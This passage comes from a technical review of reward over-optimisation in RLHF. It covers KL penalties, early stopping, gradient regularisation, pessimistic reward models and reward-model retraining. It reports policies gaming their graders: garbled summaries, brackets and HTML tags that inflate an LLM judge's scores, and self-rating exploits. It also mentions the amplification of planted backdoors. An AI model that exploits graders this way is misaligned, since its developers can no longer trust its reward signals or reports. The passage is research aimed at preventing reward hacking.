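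A low KL divergence therefore does not prove that text is normal. One of Stiennon and colleagues' final policies had a KL divergence of 18 nats, close to the 20-nat limit, and it wrote good summaries in far fewer tokens. The average KL per token can be especially misleading, because a policy can add most of its KL when it enters a loop and very little while it stays there.

The result applies less well to arbitrary gibberish. Under the theorem, behaviour incurs little KL penalty when a short program can describe it, as with silence or a repeated phrase. The string that Kwa and colleagues found does not appear to fit that description, since each of its tokens added about 10 nats to the KL divergence from the chat model. The theorem's reference model is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem. In particular, silence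 was a simple strategy, but not because it maximised the reward. The reward also came from a sentiment classifier, whereas a model of human preferences might well score an empty answer poorly.

### Why real training may miss the optimum

These results all concern policies that are optimal or that exist in principle, and real training may reach neither. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a neural network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. In that case, training with a small β may settle on a narrow policy that earns a high reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

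*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing two procedures with the same optimum. The first periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds have the same optimum as the second procedure, a single run with the coefficient β/k. In experiments, the two procedures produced matching proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The formula cannot explain this difference, so the outcome evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

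Training may never find the 20-token burst, even though the penalised objective favours it. At a β of 0.04, a policy that always wrote the gibberish would earn 2 points more penalised reward than one that always wrote the good answer. But if the burst's log-probability starts 200 nats below the good answer's, the policy will not produce it by chance in any feasible number of samples. Training could find it only through a series of intermediate texts that earned enough reward to keep the policy moving towards it.

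## What happens when the KL penalty is weakened or removed?

Theory does not settle whether a policy in training would reach high-scoring gibberish without a KL penalty. The direct test is to train with β lowered or set to zero. Experiments have given very different results. In one, β made no difference to the gold reward at a given KL divergence. In another, a model trained without the penalty got 1.9 percent of school mathematics problems right, compared with 55.5 percent for a model trained with it.

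### The same gold reward at the same distance

Gao and colleagues set the baseline for this work in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO to train policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, against these proxies. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero in all but one of the reinforcement learning experiments.

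As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell. One formula fitted the runs well:

R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constant a sets the pace of improvement, and b sets how quickly that pace falls as the policy moves further away. If b were zero, the gold reward would keep rising in proportion to d. One value of a worked for reward models of every size, while b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

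The remaining experiment varied β, with 1.2 billion parameters in both the policy and the proxy. A larger β made the KL divergence level off, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same for every β. A penalised run therefore behaved like an unpenalised run that had stopped early.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This fits the theory, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference model. But the penalty did not increase the gold reward, so it only widened the gap between the two scores, and Gao and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments.

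The policies in this experiment earned the same gold reward but different proxy rewards, so they must have differed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a pretrained model, which means drawing on its own predictions given some extra information. That reading depends on the penalised optimum being a reweighted copy of the reference model, which an unpenalised policy that stops at the same distance may not be. The penalty could therefore change how often a policy writes gibberish without changing its average gold reward.

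Gao and colleagues also warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings researchers choose before training. They mostly used default settings for PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent copy of itself. This indirectly slows the policy's drift from the reference model, so even the runs with a β of zero had some protection. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

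The paper's examples of heavily selected text come from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was a sponge, the best of 1,000 was a tornado and the best of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold reward model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. The tornado and the pothole are wrong answers, but all three responses are in ordinary English. One would expect that, because best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's own responses, so the examples give little idea of what an unpenalised policy would write after long training.

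### Final policies and early stopping

Removing the penalty looks much more damaging when researchers compare policies at the end of training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 1-billion-parameter models on the Reddit summarisation task used by Stiennon and colleagues. A larger language model compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The supervised model won 25.6 percent of the comparisons, PPO with a KL penalty won 40.2 percent, and PPO without one won 7.2 percent.

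This result is compatible with the earlier one. The penalised policy ended 9.2 nats from the reference model, and the unpenalised policy 192.6 nats. If Gao and colleagues are right, the unpenalised policy went too far along the same curve. Stopping it at about 9 nats might have produced equally good summaries, but comparing final policies can't test this.

The unpenalised policy's distance is close to the 250 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues' policy wrote its garbled gymnastics summary, also of a Reddit post, so it is plausible that this policy wrote gibberish too. But the 7.2 percent win rate could also come from summaries that are readable and consistently poor.

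A better test of early stopping would apply it to both policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann et al., 2026) did this on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions for chat assistants. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, which compared pairs of responses from a supervised model. They then trained Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes, searched for the best β at each size, and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the resulting policies against a fixed set of reference responses.

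| Training method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The unpenalised policies had win rates 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points lower than the penalised ones. This gap is the real conflict with the 2022 result, because the win rates should have matched if early stopping could do everything the penalty does.

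The algorithms may explain part of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used each batch of responses for a single update, so PPO's limit on repeated updates played no role. Their unpenalised policies were therefore less constrained than Gao and colleagues' were, although nobody has tested whether this explains the different results. An unpenalised policy may also pass its best point so quickly that periodic checks miss it.

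The gaps are also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times at 1.5 billion parameters, the penalised policy's win rate ranged from 25.1 to 38.5 percent, so a gap of a few points in one comparison is weak evidence. But the agreement across three model sizes is more persuasive.

Larger models depended less on the penalty. Reinforcement learning without it achieved none of the penalised run's improvement over the supervised model at 0.5 billion parameters, 16 percent of it at 1.5 billion, and 68 percent at 3 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the amounts of training and preference data also varied. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

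### When the grader can be fooled

The type of reward had a larger effect than any of these details. Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. For the rule-based reward, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acted as a judge, rating the response's correctness from 1 to 5 after seeing the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response. Both gave extra reward for following a required format. The table gives the share of test problems that each policy answered correctly.

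| Training method | Rule-based, 0.5B | Rule-based, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, removing the penalty did not hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and improved the smaller model by about 8 points. A program that checks the answer gives the model little to exploit, so the penalty mainly slows learning. When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy unless something restrained it.

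Without regularisation, the smaller model's run with the judge produced broken text. The judge's scores rose sharply while the true accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy filled its responses with excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which received undeservedly high scores from the judge. Because the policy found this adversarial text through ordinary training, a series of rewarded intermediate steps must have led to it, at least with this judge.

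The required format may have made those steps easier. The prompt required the model to put its reasoning and answer inside tags, so extra tags were a small departure from text it already had to write. The judge was also a small prompted language model, not a reward model trained on preferences. Ackermann and colleagues give no count of the affected responses and describe the tags only for the smaller model, so saying that tags also caused the larger model's collapse to 1.9 percent would be a guess.

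For the smaller model, the penalty kept the judge's scores at a reasonable level but improved accuracy by only 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between unpenalised runs. The rule-based result, which used the same β of 0.05, suggests that the gain was small because the penalty also held back useful learning. The researchers took that value from other experiments and did not tune it for this task. Since the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, a different value might have worked better.

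### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, called a reference reset, allows a much larger β. For a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit task, Ackermann and colleagues tried β from 0.03 to 0.08 with the ordinary penalty and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the summaries. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter one. They made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on AlpacaFarm they beat the ordinary penalty only at the smallest size.

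For the 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed β did as well as resets, and lowering β in steps during training helped but still fell short.

Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit by how sharply the average reward changes with the policy's parameters. At a sharp peak, a tiny change to the parameters loses much of the reward. True quality should not change so abruptly between similar responses, so a sharp peak probably reflects an error in the reward model. In the resets experiment, this rate of change, the gradient, became large after each reset and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

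Gradient regularisation aims for flat ground directly. The policy trains to maximise

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. To estimate the effect of the second term, the training program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference shows which way the slope gets steeper, and the update steers away from it. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

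This method used no KL penalty and did better than the penalty in every comparison in the two tables. The theory behind it is less secure because the proofs assume continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a fixed list of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a region of the landscape that is flat but wrong. Endless repetition might be such a region, because adding or removing one copy of a phrase may barely change the text's score. They did not observe this problem in their experiments.

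### Staying where the reward model is accurate

Distance from the reference model is only a rough guide to how accurately the reward model will score a response. A policy can move far from the reference model and still write text that the reward model scores accurately, or move slightly and write text that it badly overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to identify text resembling the reward model's training data and keep the policy within it.

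Their reward model has two outputs. One is the usual score, and the other is trained on the responses in the preference data to predict the next token, as an ordinary language model does. A token counts as unsupported if the second output gives it a probability below one in 10,000. PPO already uses a separate network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. The method trains the critic to predict −15, lower than any real score, after any unsupported token. The policy therefore learns to avoid such tokens, while supported tokens keep their normal value.

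Dai and colleagues first checked whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They paired responses from PPO runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then measured how often the proxy and gold reward models scored the same response higher. In three runs, this happened in 72 to 76 percent of pairs with supported responses but only 58 to 62 percent of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

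They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes. With KL penalties of various strengths, the gold reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed near the reference model. With behaviour-supported regularisation, it kept rising at larger KL divergences. These experiments suggest that distance from the reference model is a poor guide, but they are weaker evidence that developers can drop the penalty altogether, because the published algorithm still includes a KL term as an option.

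In a further test, the reward model was trained on an existing preference dataset and GPT-4o judged the responses. The behaviour-supported policy won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the initial model after 79 training steps and 61.5 percent after 158. Plain PPO won 50.8 percent and then 46.8 percent. If GPT-4o always rejects gibberish, at most 53 percent of the PPO policy's final responses could have been gibberish. If its readable responses were as good as the initial model's, the share would be about 6 percent. The slight decline could equally come from longer or duller answers. In the main experiments, plain PPO's responses grew to nearly the maximum length, which suggests padding or repetition.

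The method should block random symbols, since they would rarely appear in the preference data. It may be weaker against loops, because a language model assigns a phrase higher probability each time it repeats. After a few copies, the repeated tokens could count as supported.

Xu and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from a trained reward model. For each prompt, the supervised model writes 64 summaries, and the reward model picks its favourite. PET then adjusts the reward model to lower that summary's score relative to one from a reference policy. With S for the average score, the quantity to minimise is

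S(favourite of 64) − S(reference summary) + λ · (loss on human comparisons)

where λ is a fixed weight. The first two terms push down whatever the reward model currently likes best. The last term keeps its predictions in line with the human judgements, so a summary that people really do prefer should keep a high score.

PPO without a KL penalty had a 40.8 percent win rate with this pessimistic reward model, compared with 7.2 percent with the ordinary one. The policy ended 114 nats from the reference model, farther than the usual penalty would have allowed. Adding the penalty lowered the win rate to 36.0 percent. PET therefore worked as a replacement for the penalty in this test, though it barely improved on the 40.2 percent from an ordinary reward model with a penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, another version of the paper, adds that the ordinary reward model favoured long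 responses, while the pessimistic one showed little such bias.

It is unclear why PET protects a policy that moves so far. By the standard formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of 64 summaries moves only about 3.2 nats from the supervised model, so PET corrects errors close to the starting point. Its theoretical guarantee also covers best-of-n policies, not policies trained by PPO. Perhaps the errors it corrects, such as scoring longer summaries too highly, are the ones PPO would have exploited later. A direct search for high-scoring gibberish might still succeed.

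### Whether the penalty is necessary

Policies have done well without a KL penalty when a program checked the answers, when the reward model was pessimistic, or when training favoured flat regions of the reward. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers. It still matters when the grader is easy to exploit and nothing else restrains the policy, as with the GSM8K judge.

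The penalty is not sufficient either, and its strength needs tuning for each reward model. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a weak penalty let the policy produce text that the reward model overrated, while a strong one kept it from producing better responses that the reward model could have judged correctly. The alternatives worked at least as well in most of these tests, but the policies had no more than 7 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons came from researchers proposing a replacement.

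There is little evidence that removing the KL penalty causes gibberish. The brackets and tags are the only broken text clearly linked to a missing penalty in these ablations. The other experiments measured win rates, accuracy or gold reward, which can fall while every response remains readable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping training at the right KL distance preserved as much gold reward as the penalty did, so a developer who trains only briefly may get much of the same protection without the penalty.

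## Does training simply stop before the policy finds gibberish?

A short training run can keep a policy from producing gibberish even without a KL penalty. When training ends, the policy may still be close enough to the reference model to write ordinary language. It may also never have sampled high-scoring gibberish, and so never have been rewarded for it. Both effects can be strong, but policies have still reached broken text through a series of intermediate responses that scored well.

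### How far a short run moves the policy

In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance close to the starting policy, so we would expect this pattern if successive updates mostly pushed the policy in the same direction. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, and the KL divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

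With quadratic growth, the policy stays very close to its starting point early in a run. A policy 10 nats from its starting point after 100 steps would have been at 2.5 nats after 50 steps. It would reach 40 nats after 200 steps and 1,000 nats after 1,000 steps.

The fitted curve for gold reward, R = d (a − b log d), gives an idea of how far is too far. Its slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

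d = exp( a/b − 1 )

Gold reward peaks there and falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far out. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d ≈ 10.3, or 106 nats, and the gain is gone at d ≈ 28, or 786 nats. The policy that covered 10 nats in its first 100 steps would reach these two points after about 330 and 890 steps.

The developer does not need to stop at exactly the right moment, and stopping early loses little of the gain. Whatever the values of a and b, a run half as long as the ideal one gets 85 percent of the maximum gain, and a run twice as long gets 61 percent.

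Where gold reward peaks depends heavily on the reward model. The peak is at only 7.4 nats when b is 0.5 instead of 0.3, and at almost 3,000 nats when b is 0.2. The same number of training steps could therefore be safe with a good reward model and far too many with a poor one.

The curve describes average gold reward, so its peak also doesn't mark the point where gibberish begins. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to the KL divergence without changing either score. A policy 106 nats from its starting point could still be readable.

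### Text that the policy never samples

PPO and similar algorithms update the policy using responses it has just generated. A response with probability exp(−50) would appear an expected 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ times in 256,000 samples, so the reward model will almost certainly never score it, however high its score would be.

This calculation is easy to misuse, because almost every particular long response is that improbable. If a model's 50-token answers average one nat per token, each has a probability of about exp(−50), yet the model writes one every time it replies. The chance of sampling high-scoring gibberish depends on the total probability of all such strings. If there were exp(40) of them, each with a probability of exp(−50), a run of 256,000 samples would contain about 12.

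This total is hard to estimate but is probably very small at the start of training, since Kwa and colleagues had to search for strings that scored even moderately well.

Even a behaviour that the policy does sample may spread slowly if it is rare. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works this out for a policy that mixes several behaviours. Behaviour i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the policy's average reward is R̄. Under gradient ascent, the logit that sets the behaviour's probability changes at the rate

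wᵢ ( rᵢ − R̄ )

The factor wᵢ slows the growth of a rare behaviour even when the behaviour's reward is far above average. With only two behaviours, the time the better one needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so starting at one in a million takes about 1,000 times as long as starting at one in 1,000.

Natural gradient ascent, a different update rule, removes most of this delay. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the policy's distribution, which removes the factor wᵢ from the formula. This gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a behaviour's probability grows at a rate proportional to its current value times the behaviour's advantage. A behaviour that starts at one in a million then takes only twice as long to become common as one that starts at one in 1,000. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack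 a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how policies trained on checkable answers collapse onto a single strategy, derives a noisy version of the replicator equation for language models. It is therefore unclear how much delay to expect in a large network.

Both equations average over every response the policy could write. In a real run, a behaviour that never appears in the samples contributes nothing to the update. Once it does appear, it can spread fast. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reports that the success rate of a planted behaviour rose from 0 to 0.2 percent before reinforcement learning to between 40 and 98 percent after it, because the behaviour earned more reward.

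### Reaching gibberish by stages

The over-optimised summaries from Stiennon and colleagues are a serious problem for the sampling argument. Their policy ended about 250 nats from its reference model, so no feasible number of samples from the reference model would have contained the gymnastics summary. The policy still learned to write it, and must have reached it through a series of texts, each only a little stranger than the last.

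Suppose some gibberish starts 50 nats below the policy's usual text, and ten intermediate stages lead to it, each 5 nats less probable than the one before. While the policy is at one stage, the next appears in about one of every 148 samples, since exp(−5) ≈ 1/148. If each stage lasts for a tenth of the run's 256,000 samples, the next one appears about 170 times. As long as each stage earns more reward than the last, that gives the policy plenty of examples to learn from, and it can reach the gibberish despite the original 50-nat gap.

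Best-of-n sampling, which draws only on the starting policy, can't move in stages like this. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is only about 10 nats for the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried, 60,000. Reaching 106 nats would take about 4 × 10⁴⁶ responses to each prompt.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n because its selections compound. If a policy learned to write exactly as if it had drawn two of its own responses and kept the better one, then repeated the process from its new state, each round would double the effective n. After 155 rounds, it would have moved as far as if it had made a single choice among 4 × 10⁴⁶ responses. Real training can't reproduce the winners' distribution that exactly from a limited sample, but the example shows why the number of samples in a run doesn't limit how far the policy can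 move as it does in best-of-n.

An update also changes the probability of text that the policy hasn't sampled. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the effect of each update into two components. The first depends on the similarity between the model's internal representations of two contexts. If those similarities are never negative, this component gives a rewarded token the largest boost in every context, including ones where the policy never wrote it. The representations were fairly similar in the two models Tomihari measured, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means they point in the same direction). The second component can distinguish between contexts better, so the overall effect is less uniform. But this spillover may help explain how "pls" and the triple question mark got into summaries of posts on unrelated subjects.

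A quirk can spread even when the reward model gives it no credit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a small policy in which some responses carry a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more frequent when it was more common among high-quality responses, and rarer when it was more common among poor ones. Odd punctuation could spread this way if it happened to accompany summaries that scored well for other reasons. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It mainly concerns misaligned behaviour, but the same measurements could be made on stray symbols or repeated phrases.

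Whether training reaches gibberish then depends on whether each stage scores better than the one before. Since random gibberish scores low, slightly garbled text may usually lose reward long before heavily garbled text could gain any. A policy would have to cross that dip to reach the strings that researchers find by direct search, and training that increases reward step by step tends not to take it across. There was apparently no such dip before the brackets and HTML tags that fooled the GSM8K judge. Where reward rises all the way to gibberish, a short run only limits how far the policy gets.

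### Learning rates and PPO clipping

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much a policy has been trained, because developers also choose how large each step is. In Tomihari's analysis, each step changes a token's log-probability in proportion to the learning rate, provided the steps are small. RLHF typically uses a low learning rate, and developers often add gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient before each update. If the square root of the KL divergence grows in proportion to both the learning rate and the number of steps, halving the learning rate reduces the KL divergence after the same number of steps to a quarter.

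The scale of the reward affects the choice of stopping point much less than it affects the choice of β. Gao and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts for the scale of the loss, so multiplying every score by 10 would barely change how fast an unpenalised policy moves. A stopping point chosen for one reward model therefore doesn't need to change merely because another gives larger scores.

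PPO has its own brake, which works token by token. For each token in a batch, it computes

ratio = (probability under the policy now) / (probability under the copy that generated the batch)

With the common clipping setting of 0.2, a token from a better-than-expected response stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2, an increase of 0.18 nats in log-probability. Its probability can still drift a little further because updates for other tokens affect it too.

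Clipping slows the policy's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit the total drift, because the ratio's denominator comes from a newer copy of the policy with every batch. At 0.18 nats per batch, a token could gain 10 nats in 55 batches, enough to make the fresh gibberish in the earlier examples likely. With only one update per batch, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

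### Why reinforcement learning stays close on its own

Reinforcement learning may also naturally tend to stay near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the model at each new task while its scores on these benchmarks hardly changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only by losing old abilities.

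To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's own responses and two from responses from elsewhere, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own responses reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The divergence evidently stayed small because these methods sampled from the current policy, which keeps each update within text that is already fairly likely under that policy.

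These results are indirect evidence about gibberish. At least two of the six benchmarks (instruction following and coding) require the model to produce text, and a policy that had degenerated into gibberish would fail them. But the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues emphasise runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty. Theirs averages over the original model's responses, so it mostly reflects text that the policy has stopped writing. Suppose a policy writes a string of gibberish 1 percent of the time, the original model gives that string a probability of exp(−200), and the two otherwise agree. The KL divergence in the RLHF penalty is then about 1.9 nats, while the one in *RL's Razor* is only 0.01.

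Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that if the reward is either 0 or 1, then under certain conditions policy-gradient training converges to the policy that always succeeds and is closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence in the direction RLHF uses. If the policy can represent any distribution, this closest policy writes only the original model's successful responses, in their original proportions. A model that already succeeds 5 percent of the time needs to move only −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats, and more training would not move it beyond that.

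A typical reward model has no such stopping point, because a response can always score a little higher. If the top-scoring response is gibberish with a probability of exp(−200) under the original model, the closest optimal policy is 200 nats away from that model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a policy to stay close to the original model during a long run against a reward model, and the experiments didn't include such a run. They also don't show whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

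Shenfeld and colleagues ruled out rounding as an accidental limit on how far training moves a model. Many developers store a model's parameters in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that it rounds the smallest updates away. Training at higher precision preserved those updates, but the models performed identically.

### Long runs with different kinds of reward

Limited training may still help explain why gibberish is rare, even though reasoning models have made long reinforcement learning runs common. Much of the extra training uses answers that a program can check. Gibberish almost never contains the right answer, so this training does not encourage the policy to write gibberish in its answers. The reasoning before the answer can still become harder to read, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

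OpenAI's o3 is a partly documented example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studies four checkpoints, from early to late, of a capabilities-focused o3 run without safety training. Earlier work found that the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded as this run progressed. That change is important, but a reader can still follow such reasoning. The "disclaim disclaim" passages are closer to degenerate text, but the main run may not have caused them.

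Runs on learned rewards are more concerning, which is why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero. Trouble can also arise in short runs. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a self-described toy project, Zhong (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3.5-2B on ratings that it gave its own answers. After each answer, a follow-up prompt asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Each run lasted 600 steps of 64 responses, or 38,400 responses in total.

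Zhong repeated this with 60 random seeds. All the runs started from the same model, and within each of two versions of the rating question they used the same prompts in the same order, but the results varied widely. Some models claimed to have feelings or expressed love for the universe. One used a fluent exploit, praising its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks. Another outcome was "hyphenated word salad", which is clearly degenerate. So a policy can reach broken text in far fewer than 256,000 samples, and whether it does depends partly on chance.

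Zhong's set-up is unusually fragile because the policy grades its own answers, so every update can change the ratings as well as the answers. An ordinary reward model stays fixed during a run. Even so, self-generated rewards don't always lead to gibberish. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems, with its own most common answer treated as correct. The model became narrower rather than nonsensical, with shorter reasoning, less varied responses and a lower chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

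For a released model trained with both a reward model and checkable answers, the total number of steps is a poor measure of its exposure to adversarial text. The number of updates against the reward model is a better one, and it may be small even in a very long run. The two kinds of training can still interact. Long training on checkable answers may change how the policy writes, and a reward model trained on comparisons of older responses would then have to score text less similar to its training data.

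## How much does retraining the reward model on fresh samples help?

A reward model learns from an early policy's responses but must then score a later policy's responses. Retraining it on fresh samples brings its training data up to date. In the most detailed experiment on repeated rounds, which used almost no KL penalty, retraining prevented the collapse that followed a single round. But people can only reject gibberish they see, so retraining usually corrects a failure after the policy has begun to produce it.

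### How a new comparison lowers a bad score

Once training has moved the policy away from the kind of text in the original comparisons, the developers sample its current responses, ask people to compare them and retrain the reward model with the new comparisons added. If people reject a response that the old reward model overrated, that response's score falls relative to the one they preferred. Further reinforcement learning then makes that kind of text rarer.

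The Bradley–Terry loss makes these corrections large where the reward model was most wrong. For each comparison, it raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's with strength σ( r(rejected) − r(preferred) ). This strength is 0.993 if the reward model scored the gibberish 5 points above the readable response and 0.007 if it scored it 5 points below, so the confident mistake is corrected about 150 times as strongly.

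Gibberish should be the easiest failure to correct by retraining the reward model on fresh samples. Labellers often disagree about ordinary text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post picked the same one 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, though most of the summaries were similar to one another. Broken text is much easier to judge, so a small number of labels should be enough.

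Retraining helps against gibberish only if the fresh samples contain some. If a fraction p of the policy's responses are gibberish and labellers compare random pairs, a share 2p(1 − p) of the comparisons sets gibberish against readable text. If one response in 10,000 is gibberish, 1,000 comparisons will include an average of 0.2 such pairs, so labellers will probably see none. If one in 100 is gibberish, they will see about 20. If 99 in 100 are gibberish, they will again see only about 20, because in nearly every pair both responses are gibberish. Choosing the less bad of two such responses gives the reward model little information about how either compares with a good answer.

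Retraining therefore works best when gibberish is common enough to notice but does not yet dominate the samples. Mixing in responses from an older policy can keep retraining effective after that point. Ziegler and colleagues did this in the comparisons they used to track progress, each of which contained two samples from the current policy and two from the original model. They could also add these comparisons to the reward model's training data.

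### Frozen and updated reward models

The first evidence came from games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, collecting new comparisons throughout training. In an ablation that collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The agents had started from random behaviour and had no reference model to stay close to, so the benefit of fresh comparisons did not depend on a KL penalty of the kind used in RLHF.

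In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more revealing test on nine games. They first trained agents with reward models that kept learning from new comparisons, up to 6,800 in all, which a program judged using the true game score. Then they froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

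The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its frozen reward model reflected all the comparisons from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued retraining, performance sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the drop was temporary.

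The amount of data can't explain this difference, because the frozen models had as much as any. More likely, the comparisons had corrected the loopholes the first agent found, and the second agent tried different behavior and found new ones. If the same is true of language models, a reward model retrained over several rounds with one policy may offer less protection when a new policy trains against it.

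Ziegler and colleagues extended the comparison to language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the online version, they trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times during a run of 2 million responses. Each time, they reinitialized the reward model from the original language model and trained it on every label collected so far. In the offline version, all the labels were for responses from the original language model.

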